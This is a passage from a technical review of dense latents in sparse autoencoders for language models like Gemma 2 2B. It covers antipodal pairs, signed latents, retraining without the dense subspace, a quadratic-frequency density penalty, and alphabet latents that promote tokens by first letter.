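One of these assumptions is that the SAE is penalised for total activation, as early SAEs were. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope are instead penalised for the number of active latents, which can favour a single latent over a pair. For example, if a signal has the values 0, 0, 4, 5 and 6 on five tokens, a bias of 0 gives a single latent that is active on three of them, while a bias of 4 gives a pair with one latent active on four. A penalty on only the number of active latents would favour the single latent, which has a density of 60 percent. For a signal with a symmetric peak, such as a normal distribution, both penalties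 favour a pair. For JumpReLU SAEs, the 50 percent ceiling on each latent's density is therefore less certain than the pairing itself.

The theory also assumes that the activations are optimal for each token, whereas a real SAE must compute them with one matrix multiplication and a simple function. The gap may be small in practice. Dorrell derived a related condition on how any two features of an optimal dictionary can be active together, and tested it on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. None of the 14 million feature pairs violated it when the text resembled the SAE's training data.

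The most doubtful assumption for language models is that only one signal is present. Suppose two signals have the values 3 and 4 on the same token. Representing them with one latent each gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, but a single latent that points at the combined vector (3, 4) gives a penalty of only 5. With an unlimited dictionary, the penalty is therefore lowest when every direction in which data occur has its own latent. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, where only one of the two signals is nonzero at a time. Only four latents became active, forming two antipodal pairs. But dense signals in a language model overlap on most tokens, so a cross is a poor model of them.

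The theory explains why SAEs use two latents for each line, but not why they divide the dense subspace into separate lines. One possible reason is that the dictionary has only 16,384 latents, and using some for combinations of dense signals might reduce the loss less than using them for sparse features.

### Letting latents go negative

If the pairs exist because latents cannot be negative, they should disappear when negative values are allowed. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues found this when they used the AbsoluteTopK function, which keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. In the worked example, this function would allow a single latent with direction d to have the value 1.4 on one token and −1.2 on another.

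An SAE with signed latents would still represent the dense signal, but with one latent instead of two. With the same threshold, that latent would be active on 62 percent of tokens instead of 31, and the 50 percent ceiling would no longer apply. Such an SAE should therefore have fewer dense latents than an ordinary one, but they should be denser.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the same idea on artificial data, where the true features are known. The data contained k pairs of features. The two features in each pair had opposite directions and never occurred together. An SAE with non-negative latents learned one decoder direction per feature, so it needed 2k latents. An SAE with signed latents needed only k, with the sign of each latent distinguishing the two features in a pair.

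*AbsTopK* (2025), the paper behind Zhu's presentation, found that one latent could likewise encode two opposed concepts in language models. In sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", the latent's sign distinguished the two. Allowing negative activations also improved reconstruction and interpretability in tests on four language models, including seven probing and steering tasks. Signed latents may therefore be useful for opposed concepts in general, not only for dense signals.

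The artificial data also show that an antipodal pair need not represent a single quantity. The paired features were separate, and shared a line only because they never occurred together. An SAE with non-negative latents learns two opposite latents whether the line carries one quantity or two separate features, so the two cannot be distinguished by geometry alone. The distribution of values along the line gives a better indication. In the artificial data, the signed latent's values had two peaks, one on each side of zero, whereas a normally distributed quantity has a single peak at zero. A context-binding pair that switches between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer could be either one quantity or two features. Plotting the residual stream's component along the pair's line, without any threshold, would help to decide which.

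### Splitting or cancelling

The pair could also result from a failure of optimisation. Suppose the encoder of latent A picks up unrelated content, so that A becomes active on tokens where s is zero. Training might then produce a second latent with the opposite decoder direction to subtract the excess. If A wrongly outputs 2 and the second latent also outputs 2, the reconstruction is 2d − 2d = 0, which is correct. The second latent would then correct A's errors without representing anything in the model.

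An optimal dictionary of the kind Dorrell studied would never use two opposite latents to cancel each other, because lowering both activations by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged and reduces the penalty. But training might not reach the optimum. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides stronger evidence against cancellation, which requires both latents to be active on the same token. It found that most pairs never are.

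Latents with high antipodality scores have nearly opposite encoders as well as decoders, which is further evidence against cancellation. To cancel A's errors, a second latent would have to be active when A is, but a latent with the opposite encoder direction tends to be inactive then. The AbsoluteTopK result is also hard to reconcile with cancellation, since allowing negative values would not stop A from making errors, and a correcting latent would still be useful. Some individual pairs may involve cancellation, but it is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

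A non-negative SAE would split any two-sided signal into a pair of latents, whether or not the model used that signal, so finding a pair does not establish that the dense signal belongs to the model. Sun and colleagues tested whether it does by removing the dense subspace and training new SAEs.

### Dense features without pairs

Dense features also appear in tools other than SAEs, where they do not always form pairs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a short note by Brian Chen and Josh Batson on the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Anthropic presents the results in this collection as preliminary.

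An SAE reconstructs its input, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the transcoder's features describe what the MLP does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features. Many of the dense features relate to tokenisation or grammar. One is active on content words, another on newlines and a third on commas. A fourth marks places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and a fifth marks possible ends of sentences or clauses. They were a little surprised to find interpretable dense features, because a dictionary of 30 million features has ample room to split them into sparser ones. Because these features had not been split, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have some interpretable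 role, including the four they could not explain.

They looked for antipodal pairs by joining each feature's decoder vectors for all the MLP outputs into one long vector and comparing these vectors by cosine similarity, but found none. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5 with one another. The two features about where sentences can end were the best candidates for a pair, because their meanings are nearly opposite, but their similarity was only −0.14, whereas two antipodal SAE latents would be close to −1.

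Anthropic's explanation is that SAEs and transcoders solve different problems. An SAE has to represent the state of the residual stream, so if that state contains s·d, the SAE needs latents for both signs of s. The features a transcoder needs depend on what the MLP does with s. Let v be a direction in the MLP's output, and suppose the transcoder's features cannot be negative either.

| What the MLP adds to the residual stream | Transcoder features needed | Their decoder directions |
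|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on s | None | None |
| s·v when s is positive, otherwise nothing | One | v |
| v times the size of s, whatever its sign | Two | Both v |
| s·v for either sign of s | Two | v and −v |

An SAE trained on the MLP's input would learn the same two opposite latents in all four cases. The transcoder has an antipodal pair only in the last case, where the MLP's response to a low value is the exact reverse of its response to a high one. There is no reason to expect this, because an MLP is not linear. For example, it might promote a full stop when a sentence could end, and do something unrelated to full stops when the sentence could not end.

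The lack of pairs in the transcoder is therefore compatible with Dorrell's account of SAEs, but is weak evidence for it. The note covers ten features of one transcoder in a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B, so the model differs as well as the tool. A cleaner comparison would train an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer of the same model, find the antipodal pairs in the SAE, and check which transcoder features respond to each direction in a pair and what those features write.

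## Whether dense latents are artifacts of training

An SAE's training loss does not limit how often any single latent fires, so dense latents could appear even if the model had no dense features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in a 2025 research note, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The latents' densities add up to the average L0, so an L0 penalty depends on their average density and not on how density varies between latents.

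Suppose an SAE has 100 latents, one with a density of 0.5 and 99 with a density of 0.005. On an average token, 0.5 + 99 × 0.005 = 0.995 latents are active. If all 100 latents instead had a density of 0.00995, the average would be the same, and so would a penalty on the number of active latents. Training will therefore keep the dense latent if it reduces reconstruction error more than the same number of activations spread over sparse latents would. TopK SAEs have the same property because k fixes only the average density.

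Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that training stops moving a JumpReLU latent's threshold when activations right at the threshold reduce the squared error by λ on average, where λ is the weight of the L0 penalty. The required reduction is the same for a latent active on half of all tokens as for one active on a thousandth of them. If most activation vectors have a large component along some direction, a latent for that direction reduces the error by more than λ on most tokens.

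The training method also affects how many dense latents appear. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with Gated SAEs, which penalise the size of activations and compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. With about 70 latents active per token, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small separate cluster of very dense latents. The Gated SAEs lacked this cluster but had more latents with densities between 0.01 and 0.1. In Zhang and Wang's survey, the densest latent of a typical TopK SAE was active on about 60 percent of tokens, compared with 99 percent or more for the other designs. In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10 percent of latents were active on more than 90 percent of tokens. The usual share is 0.02 to 0.04 percent, so this SAE probably failed to train properly.

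Dense latents also tended to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found this for latents with a density above 0.1, though the effect was weaker in sparser SAEs, and they cite a similar result for TopK SAEs by Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly (2024). This is weak evidence that dense latents are artifacts, because real features can also be hard to explain. For example, a context-binding latent, whose meaning seems to change from document to document, would do badly on any test that requires a single explanation.

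### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether the cause lies in the training procedure or in the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. They then found the subspace that its dense latents span and removed it from the activations. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, each activation vector x becomes

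x − QQᵀx

Finally, they trained a new SAE on the altered activations. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did all of this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

In both cases, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the workshop version of the study, reports that no new dense latents appeared, while the full paper reports "virtually no" dense latents.

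This result counts against the idea that an SAE produces dense latents whatever data it receives. Suppose the activations had no structure and the same variance in every direction, and the loss alone caused a few latents to become dense. Removing the subspace of those latents would leave the remaining dimensions equally unstructured, so a new SAE should develop dense latents there too. A lower L0 can't explain the drop in dense latents either. In a TopK SAE with a fixed k, the densities always add up to k (provided at least k latents are positive on each token), so the activity must have moved to sparser latents.

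The L0 argument and the retraining result are compatible, because the L0 penalty allows dense latents while the activations determine whether they have anything to represent.

### What the control leaves open

The control matched the number of latents removed, but Sun and colleagues do not report matching their variance, which probably differed greatly between the two sets. If a latent has activation a on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest, its variance is p(1 − p)a². This is 0.21a² for p = 0.3 and about 0.004a² for p = 0.004. At the same strength, the dense latent therefore has about 53 times the variance of the sparse one, which would have to be about seven times as strong to match it.

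Another possible explanation is that an SAE assigns dense latents to whichever directions vary most, because the squared error is largest along them. Once those directions are removed, the remaining ones might all vary too little to justify a dense latent. Dense latents would still be caused by the activations, but by the size of a signal, regardless of its role in the model.

The other evidence from the study is mixed. Most dense latents are not aligned with the directions of greatest variance, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But many of those at layer 25 are nullspace latents, and Sun and colleagues looked for dense latents in the effective null space because it contains much of the residual stream's length. That length could well be why SAEs devote latents to this space.

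The control probably removed more dimensions than the removal of the dense subspace did. Dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them may span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 unpaired sparse latents can span 100. A better control would remove high-variance directions from outside the dense subspace until the lost variance was the same. If dense latents persisted after that but not after removal of the dense subspace, variance alone could not explain the difference.

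Even with such a control, retraining could not show that the model uses the dense subspace. The SAE learns only from recorded activations, so a direction that was large on most tokens but had no effect on the output would give the same result. At the last layer, the model can use the subspace only to change the logits or their scale. The direct test would be to remove the dense subspace while the model runs and check whether predictions worsen more than when another subspace of equal variance is removed. Sun and colleagues did intervene on individual dense latents, and the effects ranged from large to negligible.

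### Stability over training and across random seeds

In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues counted the dense latents throughout training. The counts stayed constant after about 100,000 steps, so dense latents are not a sign of unfinished training or a result of noise late in training. But this stability would also be expected under the L0 argument, because a fully trained SAE should keep dense latents if they are an efficient way to reduce the error.

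The dense subspace also recurs across random seeds (different starting weights), although the individual latents within it do not. This recurrence is hard to attribute to chance, but ordinary latents show a similar pattern, which makes it less distinctive. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on each of ten models. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another SAE. Only 44 to 68 percent of latents recurred. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces latents span largely recur even where the individual latents do not.

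Delisle and Tan studied one cause of such differences. In the middle layers of many models, a few coordinates take extreme values at certain positions in the text. These massive activations can put most of the variance, up to 99.9 percent, along the first principal component. This direction is well defined, but SAEs usually reconstructed it from several dozen latents that were only partly aligned with it, and almost none of these latents recurred across seeds.

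A two-dimensional example shows why the loss allows this. To rebuild the vector (6, 0), an SAE can use one latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 6, or two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 5, because their second components cancel. TopK does not penalize large activations, so both solutions are equally good as long as k is large enough. A penalty on total activation would favour the single latent, whose total is 6 rather than 10. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to SAEs for GPT-2 and looked at the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. The share of these that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the main direction changed by less than 1 percent.

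These latents need not be dense, since massive activations can be confined to a few positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were active almost only on the first token. But a dense subspace gives an SAE similar freedom, so which individual dense latents it learns can be an artifact of training even if the subspace is not.

This freedom also complicates experiments that remove one latent at a time. Removing the first of the two latents in the example leaves 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, −4), which has a sideways part that the original vector lacked. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the sideways parts of the most important latents caused 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latents. A large effect on the model's predictions may therefore come from sideways parts that no longer cancel, so it does not prove that the model uses the latent's direction.

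### A penalty on high density

Smith and colleagues took a different approach and changed the loss so that dense latents became expensive. They call the new term a quadratic-frequency penalty, where "frequency" means activation density. It can be written as

λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i / p₀)

Here p_i is the density of latent i, estimated on each batch of training data, and the sum runs over all latents. The constant p₀ sets the density at which the penalty becomes noticeably larger than the L0 penalty. For latents with density far below p₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the two penalties are almost the same. For latents with density far above p₀, the penalty grows with the square of the density.

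The table applies the formula to the 100 latents from the start of this section, with λ = 1 and p₀ = 0.1. The last row replaces the dense latent with ten latents that divide its tokens between them.

| Densities | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent at 0.5, 99 at 0.005 | 0.995 | 3.52 |
| 100 latents at 0.00995 | 0.995 | 1.09 |
| Ten latents at 0.05, 99 at 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.27 |

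The penalty for the dense latent rises from 0.5 to 3, while the penalty for each sparse latent rises by only 5 percent. Smith and colleagues also considered the simpler option of penalising only the squares of the densities. For a given average density, this amounts to minimising the variance, so it would push all latents toward the average and eliminate very sparse latents along with dense ones.

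The new penalty can lower density without any change in the model. Take again the standard normal signal that two opposite latents represent with a threshold of 0.5, each active on 31 percent of tokens. That threshold is the best one under an L0 penalty of weight λ = 0.25, because representing a value s reduces the squared error by s² and 0.5² = 0.25. Under the quadratic-frequency penalty, a small increase in density costs 1 + 2p/p₀ times as much as before, so the best threshold θ satisfies

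θ² = λ(1 + 2p/p₀)

where p is the density at that threshold. With p₀ = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 1.01 and each latent's density falls to 16 percent. With p₀ = 0.01, the density is 5 percent, and neither latent counts as dense any more. The signal is the same in all three cases, but the share of its variance that the pair misses rises from 3 percent to 21 and then 56 percent, unless other latents make up for it.

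Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B IT. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents and chose p₀ to suppress those with densities above roughly 0.1. The penalty largely eliminated these latents and barely changed the distribution of the other densities. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU SAEs but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs kept their advantage over Gated ones in this test, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suspected in 2024 that removing dense latents might eliminate it.

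### Weighting interpretability by density

To find out whether the new SAEs were easier to understand, the team had a language model explain each latent based on passages that activated it. The model then used the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent would activate on other passages. The latent's score was the rank correlation between estimated and actual activations.

Researchers usually average such scores over all latents, so a handful of opaque dense latents barely affects the result. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents with a density of 0.005 and a score of 0.8, and 100 latents with a density of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. The plain average is 0.80, but on a typical token, 80 sparse latents and 30 dense ones are active, so more than a quarter of the active latents are opaque. Weighting each score by the latent's density gives 0.64. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted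 average alongside the plain one.

The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern. On the weighted averages, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, while Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. The weighted score fell as L0 increased for nearly all SAEs, but for those with the new penalty it rose again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues could not explain this rise. In both kinds of JumpReLU SAE, denser latents were on average harder to explain, although some of the densest latents that remained under the penalty were interpretable.

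### The dispute over the penalty

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement. They had not tested the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering, and they thought that some dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. The penalty might also split a dense latent into several sparser ones that were just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". It encourages such splitting because replacing one dense latent with ten sparser ones cuts the total penalty from 3.52 to 1.27 (last row of the table).

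The weighted scores are a partial check on this worry. Splitting one latent with a density of 0.5 into ten with a density of 0.05 keeps the total weight the same, so the weighted average would not change if the pieces were as hard to explain as the original. The higher scores suggest that the pieces, or whatever else replaced the dense latents, were somewhat easier to explain.

But a latent can be easy to explain without matching anything in the model. If a model stored position in a sentence as one continuous quantity, an SAE could split it into latents for the second word, the third word and so on. Each latent would have a clear explanation, but the set would hide the single direction the model uses. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that dense latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace and that splitting them could take the SAE further from the model's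 features even as the scores improved.

The same reader asked why the spread of densities should matter at all. The usual sparsity loss is related to how briefly one can describe the activations, whereas the new term seemed ad hoc. A calculation with the 100 latents supports this objection. If the latents are independent, recording which of them are active takes about 5.5 bits per token when one has a density of 0.5 and the others 0.005, and about 8 bits when all have the same density. By this measure, which ignores how strongly each latent is active, the dictionary with the dense latent allows a shorter description, but the new penalty discourages such a dictionary.

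In their replies, the researchers agreed that something like this was plausible. They presented the penalty as a proof of concept and said they would have checked it further if they had continued working on SAEs. One of them defended ad hoc training methods in general, arguing that they have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores met that condition.

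Sun and colleagues also criticised the penalty, arguing that their retraining result undermines the case for removing dense latents. Google nevertheless used a version of the penalty for every model in Gemma Scope 2, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues report that the more active of the remaining latents are still slightly harder to interpret. If the Gemma 3 models have a dense subspace, these SAEs must spread it over sparser latents or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. Comparing their error inside that subspace with that of an SAE trained without the penalty would show how much they lose.

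### Setting aside room for dense directions

Instead of penalties, Sun and colleagues recommend SAE designs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Delisle and Tan's method, which they call bypass, does this for a single direction. They remove the first principal component from the activations, train an SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. If v is the component's unit direction and μ the average activation vector, then

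x̂ = μ + SAE(x − μ − vvᵀ(x − μ)) + vvᵀ(x − μ)

In this formula, SAE(·) is the trained SAE's output. The last term is one number per token, which can be positive or negative and has no sparsity constraint, so a two-sided signal along v doesn't need a pair of latents.

Bypass helped most where one direction dominated. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whose first component accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle of the network, bypass reduced the error in the remaining directions by a third. In the other models Delisle and Tan tested, including Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was at most 5 percent. They also tested Pythia-1.4B at different depths. At its final layer, where the first component accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, the most important latents already recurred across seeds, and bypass brought no improvement. If Gemma's last layer is similar, setting aside one direction would have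 little effect on its dense latents, most of which are only weakly related to the first component anyway.

The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 offer another way to set capacity aside. Some of them have a skip connection, a learned matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output alongside the sparse latents:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix can represent the linear part of the MLP's computation on every token without using any latents. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the matrix improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. An ordinary SAE cannot use an unrestricted matrix this way because its target is its own input, so the matrix could copy the input and leave the latents nothing to reconstruct.

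An SAE would therefore need a skip connection limited to a small subspace. Researchers could remove the dense subspace, train an SAE on the rest, and then add QQᵀx back to its output. The retraining experiment already contains most of this design. It would keep the dense signals intact and free the latents for sparse features, but it would not explain the dense signals. Researchers would still have to find which directions within the subspace the model uses, for example by measuring their effects on the logits.

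## Features that promote tokens by their first letter

Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, called alphabet latents, raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. Of the model's dense latents, these have the effect on the logits that is easiest to recognise. Sun and colleagues found them from the weights alone, by multiplying each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix. A latent qualifies if at least 90 percent of its 100 most promoted or 100 most suppressed tokens start with the same character, ignoring any leading space. At layer 25, 114 latents qualify, and 21 of them are dense. No earlier layer has dense alphabet latents.

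The table shows some of their examples, with leading spaces left out.

| Letter | Density | Share of the 100 tokens that start with it | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.16 | 98% | RI, rb, getR, ri |
| T | 0.16 | 99% | TT, TC, tc, TG |
| M | 0.15 | 97% | MM, m, mm, mf |
| C | 0.14 | 93% | getC, CC, setC, Cs |
| U | 0.11 | 93% | UA, U, UT, UF |
| S, especially "Sl" | 0.006 | 95% | SL, sl, Slide |
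| B, especially "Br" | 0.006 | 91% | BR, Br, Bra |
| C, especially "Cu" | 0.006 | 91% | Cur, CUR, cur, Kur |

Even if a tenth of the vocabulary started with R, 100 tokens drawn at random would include only about ten of them, so a share of 98 percent is not due to chance. The sets also mix uppercase and lowercase letters, so the latents don't simply track capitalization. Still, "first letter" is an approximate label. The tokens "getR" and "setC" start with other letters, though in programming names such as getRow and setColor, their capital letter starts a new word. "Kur" shares only its sound and last two letters with "Cur".

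The top tokens of the dense latents are mostly one or two letters long, and 100 tokens are a tiny part of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000. The test therefore cannot show whether the R latent also promotes longer tokens such as "river" and "really". *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* describes a similar case in GPT-2 Small. One latent's top tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters, but the scores for the whole vocabulary suggested that it promoted all-capital tokens in general.

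Bloom and Lin checked such cases with a method from genetics that they call token set enrichment analysis. They rank the vocabulary by a latent's scores and go down the ranking, adding to a running total for each token in a chosen set and subtracting for every other token. If the total climbs high early, the latent promotes the set as a whole. They mention first letters as one way to define a set. Applying the method to all tokens that start with R would show how far the R latent's effect extends beyond short fragments.

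### The effect on probabilities

Take an idealised R latent that adds the same amount c to the logit of every token starting with R and leaves all other logits alone. The softmax then multiplies the weight of each R token by exp(c). If these tokens together held a share P of the probability, their new share is

P·exp(c) / (1 − P + P·exp(c))

With P = 5 percent and c = 1, the numerator is 0.05 × 2.718 = 0.136 and the denominator is 0.95 + 0.136 = 1.086, so the share rises to 12.5 percent. Subtracting 1 instead lowers it to 1.9 percent. In both cases, the R tokens keep their ratios to one another, so if "red" was three times as likely as "river" before, it still is.

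| Share before | After adding 1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the model gives tokens starting with R a total probability of 5 percent, adding 1 to their logits raises the score by 0.92 when the next token starts with R and lowers it by 0.08 when it does not. The boost therefore improves the average score only where more than 8.2 percent of next tokens start with R.

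The R latent is active on 16 percent of tokens, but far fewer than 16 percent of English words start with R, so it must often be active before words that start with other letters. The T latent has the same density, even though T starts several times as many words in running text. A latent that promotes R may be active where R is more likely than usual but still unlikely. A latent that suppresses R could easily be active this often too, and the published examples are not enough to tell the two kinds apart. The effects of latents for different letters must also overlap, because more than two of the 21 dense latents are active on an average token.

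In the real model, the latent affects R tokens unevenly. If it adds 1.5 to the logit of "RI" and 0.5 to the logit of "red", it multiplies the odds of "RI" against "red" by exp(1), about 2.7.

### Broad and narrow latents

Each letter has several latents, and their densities differ widely. The R latent is active about 27 times as often as the "Br" latent. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. An SAE with few latents does best to cover all B tokens with one, but an SAE with more can reduce its error further by using a separate latent for "br". Sun and colleagues suggest that the frequency of letter sequences may determine which prefixes get their own latent.

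The direct effects of a broad and a narrow latent can also add up. Suppose the B latent adds 1 to the logit of every token starting with "b", and the Br latent adds another 2 to those starting with "br". The odds of "bread" against "sun" then grow by a factor of exp(3), about 20, and the odds of "bread" against "bake" by exp(2), about 7.4. The odds of "bread" against "bring" stay the same.

Finding both broad and narrow latents in one dictionary does not show that splitting has occurred, because the model itself might have both kinds of feature. Sun and colleagues used a single dictionary size for this part of their study, but Gemma Scope also includes SAEs with about 65,000 latents, so the two sizes could be compared at layer 25. If splitting explains the range, the larger dictionary should have more prefix latents, and its broad latents should be less dense or absent.

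### The current token's letter

Earlier work on first letters in Gemma 2 2B concerned the token the model has just read. In the phrase "the red", a latent for the current token's first letter is active on "red", where it represents the R. An alphabet latent would promote R one position earlier, on "the", where the model has to predict "red".

Chanin and colleagues studied latents for the current token with prompts that asked for a word's first letter. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read this letter from the residual stream at the word itself, and looked for SAE latents that detected the same letter. At layer 0, they found a clear case of splitting, with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To measure splitting, they built a classifier from the single best latent for a letter, added more latents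 one at a time, and counted each addition that clearly improved the result. *SAEBench* (2025) made this procedure a standard test for SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it, and counts an added latent only if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at least 0.03.

Chanin and colleagues' main finding was a less orderly kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. A layer-3 latent for words starting with "s" was active on most such words but not on "short", where a second latent, specific to that word, was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting the second latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but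 this no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe direction.

The sparsity constraint explains absorption, because using one latent for "short" is sparser than using two and can reconstruct the input just as well. The same incentive applies to alphabet latents at the output, so the Br latent may contain the whole effect of the B latent and replace it wherever "br" is likely. The B latent would then have a lower density than the signal it represents. A simple check would be to record whether the two latents are ever active on the same token.

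### First letters in the unembedding matrix

A single direction can promote all tokens that begin with R only if their unembedding rows have something in common. Most of the evidence on spelling comes from the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) reports that probes of the embeddings of the open model GPT-J detected a letter in a token 95.2 percent of the time when the letter came first and 94.5 percent when it came second. GPT-J's embeddings therefore contain a lot of information about spelling, but barely more about the first letter than the second.

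In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained probes on the embeddings of four models to name the letter at a given position in a token. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes named the first letter with more than 80 percent accuracy and did steadily worse on later letters. For Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, they did far worse even on the first letter.

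How far this carries over to the output depends on whether the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings). *Representational Capacity* (2026) shows that in models with separate matrices, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely perpendicular. Each matrix could still encode spelling in its own way, but a probe of one is no evidence about the other. With a tied matrix, the probe examines the unembedding directly, and *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) presents evidence that the matrix's output role shapes it more than its input role does.

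Hiraoka and Inui used a small neural network as their probe because a linear classifier could not extract the letters. This fits poorly with alphabet latents, which affect the logits through a plain dot product. The choice of tokens may explain the difference, since the study used only lowercase tokens of at least five letters, while the dense alphabet latents have their largest effects on short fragments. Perhaps letters lie along simple directions mainly for short tokens, in which case the R latent would barely promote "river". Finding 100 R tokens at the top of a ranking is also easier than classifying every token correctly.

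A model can develop such structure without being taught spelling. In the toy tasks of *Probability Signature* (2025), similarities between unembedding rows followed from the distribution of the training data. When the numbers in a task wrapped around like hours on a clock, the rows formed a ring, with the largest number next to the smallest. Tokens that start with the same letter also occur in similar places, such as alphabetical lists, so their rows may become similar too. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) uses experiments with altered training text to identify several other sources of spelling information, including a tokenizer's rules for merging characters and the meanings associated with parts of words.

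### Partial predictions or similar rows

A model may compute the next token's first letter because that information is useful before the word is determined. After "an", the next word probably starts with a vowel, and in an index, the entry after "rhubarb" probably starts with R. A tokenizer also uses short fragments such as "r" and "ri" to begin names missing from its vocabulary, so promoting these fragments could prepare the model for a rare word. On this account, the R latent represents a partial prediction that the model itself makes.

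The SAE could also produce such latents when the model computes nothing about letters. Suppose the unembedding row of "red" is (1, 1, 0) and that of "rat" is (1, 0, 1). To promote "red", the last block adds (1, 1, 0) to the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, this raises the logit of "red" by 2 and that of "rat" by 1, because the rows overlap. An SAE can split the added vector into a latent for (1, 0, 0) and another for (0, 1, 0), and reuse the first for "rat". This shared latent promotes both words, so it looks like a feature for the letter R, although the model was only predicting "red".

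Sharing latents in this way helps an SAE that has only 16,384 latents for about 256,000 tokens, or one for every 16 possible predictions. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes similar sharing among input tokens, where the most common tokens each get their own latent and rarer ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. The presence of "Kur" among tokens starting with "Cur" also suggests grouping by general similarity. But the two accounts can both be true, since a model that often needed to predict letters would benefit from having similar rows for R tokens.

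Text in which the next word is nearly certain would help distinguish the two explanations. After "the Golden Gate", the model can predict "Bridge", so a partial prediction of B adds nothing. If the B latent comes from overlapping rows of the unembedding matrix, it should still be strongly active there. If it represents a partial prediction, it should be most active where the letter is more certain than the word, as in an alphabetical index. Researchers could also test the overlap explanation without an SAE by grouping similar rows, averaging each group and applying the 90 percent rule to the averages. If few groups passed, row similarity alone would be a poor explanation of the alphabet latents.

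### Testing the latents in a running model

Sun and colleagues report no removal or steering experiments for alphabet latents. Steering at layer 25 would provide little evidence, because adding the R direction there must raise the scores of the tokens it projects onto, even if the model never uses that direction.

Researchers could learn more by deleting the residual stream's component along the direction and comparing how much predictions of R tokens and of other tokens worsen. If mainly the R-token predictions worsened, that would show that the model's predictions depend on the signal. The test would not show where the signal comes from, because deleting any component shared by "red" and "rat" would harm predictions of both.

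In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested on a larger scale whether latents promote the tokens their projections suggest. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the highest projected scores, strongly activated the latent on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked of these tokens became. This output score was near zero in the first half of the network and rose substantially in the last third.

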